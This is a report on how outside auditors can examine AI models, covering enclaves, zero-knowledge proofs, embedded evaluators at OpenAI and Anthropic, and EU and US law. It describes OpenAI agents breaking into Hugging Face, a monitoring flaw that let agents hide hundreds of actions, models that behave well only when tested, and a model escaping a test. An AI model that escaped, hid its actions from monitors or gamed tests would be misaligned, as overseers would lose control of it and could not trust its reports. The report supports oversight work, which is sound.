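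Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. *TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded data centres resist these attacks better, and Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check a machine's location or accept only specified processors. These measures help against outsiders, but in an audit, the party with the strongest motive to attack the machine may be the one hosting it. A developer hosting it could try to steal the auditor's questions, and an auditor hosting it could try to steal the model's weights. The natural host is a company with no stake in either, but several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models.

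An auditor could also run the same audit on two makes of enclave. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the other. A forger who needs both signatures then has a 0.25% chance of success, but the chance that at least one enclave leaks the secrets rises from 5% to 9.75%. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, which favours two enclaves for an open model and one for a secret model.

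### How a zero-knowledge audit works

A zero-knowledge proof does not need special hardware. The developer runs the test on its own machines and produces a file which shows that it did so correctly. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that such proofs can certify a model's accuracy or fairness on a given dataset while revealing nothing else about the model. An audit has four stages:

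1. **Commitment.** The developer publishes *c*, a fingerprint of the weights *W* mixed with a random number *r*. It cannot change the weights later without changing *c*, and outsiders cannot work backwards from *c* to the weights.
2. **Computation.** The auditor supplies a test, *F*. The developer runs it and reports the result, *y* = *F*(*W*).
3. **Proof.** The developer proves that it knows values of *W* and *r* that produce both *c* and *y*.
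4. **Verification.** The auditor checks the proof against *c*, *F* and *y*, without seeing *W*.

To build the proof, software first turns every step of the computation into equations between whole numbers. Division shows how this works. To prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3, rounded down, the developer supplies a remainder of 2, and the software checks that

17 = 3 × 5 + 2

and that the remainder is at least 0 and less than 5. Only one answer passes both checks.

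The software then combines millions of such equations into polynomials, and the auditor's program tests them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at most at *d* points. If a false computation produces a polynomial of degree one million, and the program picks from 10⁷⁶ possible points, the chance that the test misses the error is at most one in 10⁷⁰. This is why checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the computation.

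### ZkAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach from running a model to training one. Under its protocol, ZkAudit, the developer commits to its training data as well as its weights. It then proves that it obtained the weights by training on that data, starting from random weights or a public model. Outsiders can then ask for tests of either the data or the weights.

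Training involves many tiny adjustments, which rounding can wipe out. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore round to the nearest whole number instead of always rounding down, using a slightly different equation. For a number *a* divided by *c*, the answer *b* must satisfy

2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*

For 18 divided by 5, this gives 41 = 40 + 1, so the answer is 4, whereas rounding down would give 3. The change raised one image model's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

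Their largest image model, a version of MobileNet v2, has a few million weights. Proving one training step on one picture took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. They estimated the cost of several audits on small models:

| Audit | Question | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Does a film recommender rank an item lower than its own scores imply? | $0.42 to within 5 percentage points, $10.59 to within 1 |
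| Copyright | Does a set of 1,020 flower pictures contain anything resembling the owner's work? | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | $8,456 |

The difference between the two censorship prices comes from sampling. To estimate a proportion to within *ε* with 90% confidence, a standard bound requires

*n* = ln(20) / (2*ε*²)

samples. That gives about 600 samples for 5 percentage points and 14,979 for 1. Five times the precision therefore costs 25 times as much.

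ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against poisoned data. A proof that the developer trained on a particular dataset is still valid if an attacker added 250 doctored documents to that dataset.

Zero-knowledge audits also leave half of the two-sided secrecy problem unsolved, because the developer runs the test and must see the questions. If the developer commits to its weights by publishing their fingerprint before it receives the questions, it cannot train that version of the model on them. But it could still train the next version on them, so the auditor would need new questions for each test.

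### Larger models since 2024

Researchers have since produced proofs for language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, which has about two thousand times as many weights as MobileNet v2. Checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. At that speed, an audit with 1,000 questions and one proof for each would take four and a half days. Few customers would wait six and a half minutes for proof of every answer, but a service could prove a random sample of answers afterwards.

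The same paper proposes a much faster method, which takes milliseconds to commit and to check. However, each proof discloses the activations and weights along a path through the model. That may be acceptable for an open model, but a developer with secret weights would have to worry about what many proofs reveal together.

*NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by producing a separate proof for each layer, so that many machines can work at once. This shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that it says can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Proof size and checking time stay constant as the model grows. However, producing the proof is usually the slower step, and constant checking time does not shorten it.

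Proving how a developer trained a large model is harder still because training takes a long time, each step depends on the ones before it, and much of it is random, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed for such proofs for models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights. It adds up measurements of individual operations, made on artificial data with one 512-token sequence at a time, so its figures for large models do not come from complete training runs.

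A 13-billion-weight model trained on 20 tokens per weight would process about 508 million such sequences. If each took one minute to prove, one machine would need nearly a thousand years to prove them all. Ten thousand machines could finish in about five weeks, but a developer would need a strong reason to pay for them.

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together while each keeps its own data hidden. It often works by splitting each number into random-looking shares held on different computers. A weight of 7 might become 12 and −5. Each computer can add its own shares, but multiplication usually requires the computers to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

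In principle, this could hide the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer without an enclave. But it is expensive, especially if the parties might cheat. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues roughly estimated in 2024 that training a small eight-layer image model this way could require up to 5 petabytes of communication, costing $450,000. Testing a finished model takes much less computation than training one, but the amount of communication still grows with the model's size.

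### Questions that a valid signature leaves open

All these methods work best when both sides know in advance what they want to compute, but an auditor may find something unexpected. If a test found security flaws in 3% of a coding model's programs, the auditor would want to read those programs, look for a common phrase in the requests, and ask the developer's staff about it. The interviews would have to take place outside the enclave, and each new analysis inside it would need code that both sides approve. At 28 minutes each, as in the 2024 pilot, 20 follow-up analyses would take both sides more than nine hours.

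A signature also cannot show that the test was the right one. A developer could prove that its model treats two groups equally on a dataset that contains hardly anyone from one of them. If a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, an enclave will correctly attest to a misleading score. The enclave pilots also tested models only through questions and answers. Fine-tuning and probes could run in an enclave if someone requested them, and Schnabl and colleagues mention fine-tuning as a possible extension.

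Both sides must also decide which results may leave the enclave. An enclave that returned full logits could expose a model's last layer, as an ordinary interface would. Even simple counts can reveal private information. If an auditor learns that 41 training records mention a certain illness, then repeats the count without one patient and gets 40, it has learned that patient's diagnosis. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that an audit function could print out the training data, in which case the developer might refuse to take part.

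| Method | What stays hidden | Whom one must trust | Cost | Feasible audits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | Weights, questions and test code | The chip or cloud company, and whoever houses the machine | About 48 times a GPU's cost per token in the 2025 prototype | Short benchmarks on small or compressed models |
| Enclave with a GPU | Weights and questions; parts of each side's code | The makers of both chips, the host and the attestation service | Under 5% slower by Nvidia's figures, plus legal work and code review | Fixed sets of questions on models that fit on one GPU |
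| Zero-knowledge proof about a finished model | Weights, but not the questions or usually the architecture | The cryptography and the proof software | 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-weight model | A few hundred questions on models of about that size |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Weights and training data, but not the architecture | The cryptography and the proof software | From tens to thousands of dollars for very small models; prohibitive for large ones | Copyright, censorship and fairness checks on small image models and recommenders |
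| Secure multi-party computation | Each side's data | The cryptography, and in cheaper versions the other parties' honesty | Up to $450,000 in data charges to train one small image model, by a 2024 estimate | Simple calculations and very small models |

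## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

An auditor has to read internal records and talk to people to learn how a developer's staff respond when a model misbehaves, and no enclave or proof can replace that work. In 2026, developers began letting a few auditors do it inside the developers' offices, as embedded evaluators.

Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, argues that tests of the finished model come too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a developer's own staff use a model, often long before its release, and many depend as much on the controls around the model as on the model itself. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, adds in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers can give embedded evaluators access under stronger security controls. As with a secure room, little except the auditors' report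 has to leave the building. Embedding should therefore ease the conflict between security and outside checking, though so far it has mostly shifted the dispute from what auditors may see to what they may publish.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the nonprofit METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

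On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question and also set the period covered, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how well OpenAI was investigating it, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR had published its own ideas for such investigations the day before. The Decoder reported that one of METR's central questions was how a model's motives arose from its training and deployment, so the agreement omitted part of what METR most wanted to know.

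OpenAI planned for two days on site. For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back a third time and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. If the work had stopped after two days, the report would have been based on about a fifth of them. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the rest, but nothing in the published terms required it to.

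The researchers spent six days on site and spoke to nine members of OpenAI's staff. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems or query the internal model that played the main part in the attack. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol, which read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the researchers. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The agreed period for the investigation was 18 days, although nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven. The article incorrectly says that OpenAI limited the investigation to a single week.

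OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and the researchers usually agreed with it on wording to mark a cut. A statement on the first page says that, apart from the marked cuts, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The researchers were free to describe the terms of their work. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

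The researchers say in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgement about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. A better redaction clause would not have removed this pressure, and readers know about it only because METR told them.

METR and Redwood were also testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them and lent them devices that never left the premises. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while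 the public got a broad summary two months later. This time, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They could tell the public less than the Hugging Face investigators, who had no direct access to OpenAI's code.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators across the industry. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Anthropic promised evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Reuters reported that Amodei also wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

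Evaluators responded with their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, came out on 18 September with more than 100 signatures. Under its conditions:

- No developer may own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings.
- Each developer should embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree.
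- Evaluators may publish their findings, methods and terms. Developers may redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a time limit.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
- Evaluators should get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, except to customers' sensitive data.

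Late that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters noted that the one-page document did not explain how evaluators should carry it out. A developer could sign the Accord and still offer evaluators terms that met none of the conditions in the letter.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Reuters reported the choice in October, Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Accenture has other business with Anthropic, which is an obvious objection to the choice. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to sell services based on Claude and to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it.

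Whether this breaks the letter's rule depends on what counts as "significant", which the letter does not define. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so a contract worth $100 million a year would be about 0.14% of it, but the same contract could matter a great deal to the executives responsible for it. A sensible test would be whether anyone who supervises Faculty's evaluators, or sets their pay, is also responsible for sales involving Anthropic's products. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical, and publishing the answer would be one way to show it.

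### The dispute over editorial control

Reuters also reported in October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

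Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

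Neither reply is a complete denial. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a model, but Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, whereas the power to approve reports would also let it block a correct one. Reuters does not say whether Faculty counts as a new firm. OpenAI's description matches the Hugging Face report but not the summer test of its monitoring system. METR and Redwood said, however, that they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

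Both companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to a competitor. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, which would also show the company what the evaluators were looking for. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That is reasonable for individuals. But if the rule applied to whole organisations, the few groups with the necessary skills would each have to pick one developer, and nobody could compare two companies' safety practices from the inside.

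### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which study the behaviour or internals of AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the Accord. The table combines Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* with press accounts of the other three agreements. A dash means these sources do not mention a term, though the agreement may still include it.

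| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Four months | – | – | Six weeks from early December; about eight more weeks intended for early 2027 |
| **Models and records** | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints; training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | The internals of models during training | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chain of thought; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
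| **Staff contact** | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings | – | Approved researchers who can explain the material |
| **Screening** | – | – | – | OpenAI approves each person, and may check security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| **Payment** | – | – | None under METR's standard policy, apart from free use of models | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
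| **Redaction** | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| **Publication** | Two reports, with methods and limitations | Findings as the work goes on | Findings after redaction | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

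Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangements and that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet. The evaluators can also ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI has not yet approved.

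Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the groups may examine. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a start, but points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Employee-level access would be most useful for that sort of question, because the answer is likely to be in messages and meetings. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

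Apollo's terms restrict what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an employee mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from a log. The rule keeps rumours out of the report. It also lets OpenAI delay or block a true account of an event that left no record, although Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

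The ban on publishing results about internal-only models has larger consequences. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so under Transluce's terms METR could not have published most of its August findings. Apollo argued that embedded evaluators were necessary partly because severe risks can arise before release, but this clause stops Transluce from publishing its evidence about unreleased models. Some secrecy about an unreleased product is reasonable, but instead of banning publication, the agreement could have delayed it until the model's release or for six months, whichever came first.

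### Three dismissals

Between Altman's pledge and the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

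The former employees see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

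A company has to be able to dismiss somebody who gives away valuable secrets, but without knowing what the three shared, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI was protecting a secret or punishing candour. The dismissals could have the same effect on other employees in either case, because an employee who does not know what they are allowed to discuss will find it safest to tell an evaluator nothing. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for evaluators to be able to speak candidly with staff and to be protected from retaliation, but it does not ask for the same protection for staff. A written list of what employees may discuss, agreed before the evaluators arrive, would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who talk to evaluators.

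### Who decides what is too sensitive

In all these arrangements, the developer makes most of the decisions. It agrees to the questions, chooses many of the records, approves at least some of the interviewers and interviewees, and redacts the report. Auditors can refuse the terms or complain publicly, but Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that they know their access comes at a cost.

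It makes sense for the developer to decide first what to remove, because it knows better than an auditor which details its competitors already have, and it bears most of the loss if a secret gets out. It can also restore a passage it wrongly removed but cannot take back a published secret, which supports caution at publication, provided that someone other than the developer later reviews the cuts.

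The word "confidential" covers both details that would help an attacker and details that would help a business rival. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Even the AI Evaluator Forum's letter accepts intellectual property as a reason to withhold information, provided the interest is "critical". One person with knowledge of the companies' dealings told Reuters that the information the companies consider crucial property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

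Auditors and boards can still learn something by asking whether the developer applies the restriction to its own staff. When OpenAI would not let METR query the main model involved in the attack, it said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and its own researchers could not use it either. This looks like a real security measure. If dozens of employees had still been using the model every day, OpenAI would have needed to explain why giving three escorted auditors access was a greater risk.

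A developer should also be able to say who would misuse the information and how. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. A hundred short quotations would be almost useless for distillation, which takes far more text. OpenAI may have feared that the passages would reveal something about how it trains its models. That would be a commercial reason, and readers can weigh it as one because METR published OpenAI's stated reason for the cut. OpenAI also had METR remove part of the name an agent had chosen for itself, again citing intellectual property.

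Security often stops being a reason to keep a flaw secret once the developer has fixed it. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards by the time their summary came out in October. The two groups had not verified the fixes, and a description of the flaws might still help somebody attack a similar system. But once an auditor has confirmed a fix, the developer should have to give a new reason to keep the details secret. Commercial secrets also lose value, but fixing a flaw does not make them safe to disclose.

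Auditors should also be able to test a developer's claim that something is technically infeasible by attempting it themselves. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct when each action in the transcripts occurred with the time and computing power available. METR's researchers then built a method for estimating the times, and OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times so that they could check the method. Since OpenAI helped, this does not suggest bad faith.

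The pattern of cuts can also give grounds for suspicion. Suppose a report has 40 findings, of which 20 are unfavourable, and the developer removes evidence from 15. If it chose those 15 without regard to how they made the company look, the chance that 12 or more were unfavourable would be about 0.4%. Cutting that many unfavourable findings would justify asking somebody independent to read the missing passages. It would not prove that the developer was protecting its reputation, because descriptions of flaws are more dangerous to publish than descriptions of things that work. Readers can do this calculation only if the auditor publishes the number of cuts and the kind of finding each one affected.

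Besides keeping information from attackers and competitors, developers have a legal reason to withhold it. In the week of the November announcement, California sued OpenAI and alleged 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro. An auditor's finding about a past incident could strengthen a case like this, so the company's lawyers may want to remove it. They could justify the removal by calling the finding "confidential", unless the agreement lists the permitted grounds.

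### Ways to check the developer's decisions

Transluce will publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This embarrasses the developer only if its refusals are unreasonable. However, an auditor cannot request a record it does not know exists. METR noticed the gaps in its first set of transcripts partly because it could question the researchers who had assembled them. Outsiders learn what to request by talking to staff, so limits on staff contact also make the published list of refusals less complete.

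Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Sharing the findings with the committee adds little risk of a leak, because the information stays with the developer. The committee can compare the full report with the public one and ask executives to explain the differences. But it is part of the governance of the company being evaluated, and the agreement, as Transluce describes it, does not require the committee to rule on disputed redactions or make its decisions public. The committee would be a better check if it had to answer each dispute in writing by a deadline, and if Transluce could publish how many disputes it had won and lost.

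**A common standard would save each auditor from negotiating conditions alone.** The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters, and Transluce will use the standard to document its conditions at OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December, that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. By his reading, the check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, and it allows their donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who gave his shares in a developer to his sister before founding his evaluation group,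 and who receives a lucrative job offer from her during the evaluation.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. An evaluator could declare all work for AI companies in the past two years and agree not to take a job with the developer for a year after the report. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address, because declaring interests doesn't remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back. METR's footnote suggests that this pressure affects even careful researchers who take no payment. A developer could reduce the pressure by committing to a fixed term of several years, or by letting an outside body choose the evaluator. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, which would protect an evaluator's funding but wouldn't secure future access.

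Appointing several evaluators lets them test each other's conclusions only if their subjects overlap. OpenAI has four, but they mostly study different things, so they will test few of each other's conclusions. Goyal and colleagues also contrast a small group of embedded evaluators who have extensive access with a larger group of auditors who have less access but more independence. The auditors could repeat some of the embedded evaluators' tests on released models. A large difference in the results would show that someone had made a mistake or that the conditions had affected the outcome.

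In an October proposal, METR said it would prefer a broad survey of misalignment across a developer's models. Mother Jones quotes its view that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as "an employee studying similar questions". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that its agreement with METR was less expansive. The agreement covers one large training run, within which METR can set its own priorities. The two sides have agreed only provisionally on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

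METR's standard is useful because anyone can check it. The developer names an employee who does comparable work, lists what that person can open, and explains each item on the list that the auditor cannot open. A similar comparison would have shown in September how much Altman's promise covered. The developer would have to defend each restriction separately, but the comparison would not justify giving every auditor access to everything, since the developer has usually vetted its employees more thoroughly and can dismiss them.

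Apollo Research published its own standard, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), before accepting OpenAI's terms. The standard proposed that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. The November agreement largely adopts this method. Apollo will examine four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and will report the questions it could not assess. Because the list of claims is fixed, readers can see if one has no verdict.

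GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. Six weeks and four months are short by that standard. Transluce was due to start in early December, so its first period on site would not end before mid-January 2027. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has published a second part of his September essay, which proposes what AI legislation should include.

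## What the law requires to be shown and allows to be withheld

An embedded evaluator sees what the developer agrees to show. A regulator with legal powers can demand more and fine a company that refuses. The European Union has given its regulator such powers over developers of general-purpose models, while California and New York rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves.

### How the EU sorts information by audience

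The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include the language models behind chatbots. Margoni and King (2026) explain that, in principle, these rules limit sensitive information to narrow audiences under a duty of confidentiality and make public the information people need to hold companies to account. For example, the public summary of a model's training data is meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

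Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk" under the Act, must also test them for large-scale dangers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details and gives signatories a recognised way to show compliance. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

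| Audience | What it receives | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training data. Companies that sign the Code also publish summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Companies that build on the model | What the model can and cannot do, and how to integrate it | Trade secrets |
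| Outside evaluators | "Appropriate" access, information and time | The Code does not say |
| The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models | Technical documentation on request. Companies that sign the Code also hand over their full framework and model reports | Very little, apart from material that national security law protects |

The Code calls for outside evaluators to test a model with systemic risk unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer then gives the AI Office any reports the evaluators wrote, as far as confidentiality terms allow, or explains why no outside evaluators took part.

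The Code does not define "appropriate", so it does not settle how deep the access must go for a particular risk, or who decides when an evaluator complains that it was too shallow. The three access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues would fill that gap, but developers don't have to follow them. The AI Office could define the term over time by telling developers when an evaluation fell short.

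### The Commission's power to look for itself

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can start by asking a developer for the documentation that the AI Act already requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance, and the developer must answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot tell whether a developer is meeting its obligations without reliable information about its model.

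If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model, as the European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, it first consults a board of national representatives. It may then request access through interfaces or other technical means, "including source code".

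Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but the rules for applying it do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access that the Commission may request:

- the model's interfaces, source code and weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while somebody is using it
- any level of access that the developer gives its own employees

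This goes further than the terms Transluce accepted from OpenAI in November. A developer that refuses also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Here too, the access must be "appropriate" to the aims of the evaluation, but the Commission decides first what that means. Its decision must specify the components it wants, the technical means and the deadline, and the developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. A developer that thinks the Commission has asked for too much would have to challenge the decision in court.

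The regulation also lets the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that could record its tests, so that the developer cannot learn the questions. Private auditors usually have to solve this problem by contract. Switching off session logs weakens security, because they also help to reveal intruders. The Commission may require it only as far as is needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A sensible compromise would be for the Commission to keep its own log and let the developer see connection times and data volumes, but not the questions or answers.

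The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, but they may still cause difficulty, because the groups with the most experience testing closed models, such as METR and Apollo Research, have agreements with the companies the Commission would want them to examine.

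### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), and it first used them that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates those requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

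Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The other concerned safety and security. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and how they respond to the evaluators' safety recommendations. Because the Commission asked about security and outside access together, it is harder for a company to answer one question by pointing to the other.

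In October the Commission turned to the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that the incidents raised the question whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Punto Informatico reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

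Both sides can find support in the Act. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had not meant to test its agents in the real world, so a court would have to decide whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing. The answer matters most for models that a developer uses only internally, including the one that played the main part in the attack.

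On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about changes to the companies' security and safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

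All of this is still the first step in enforcement, which Virkkunen told ECO always begins with requests for information. The Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation when Uuk wrote in late November. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, with several politicians and researchers, urged the EU to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The Commission has begun to do so by setting up its own secure test environments for the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

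### What California and New York ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights and how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks.

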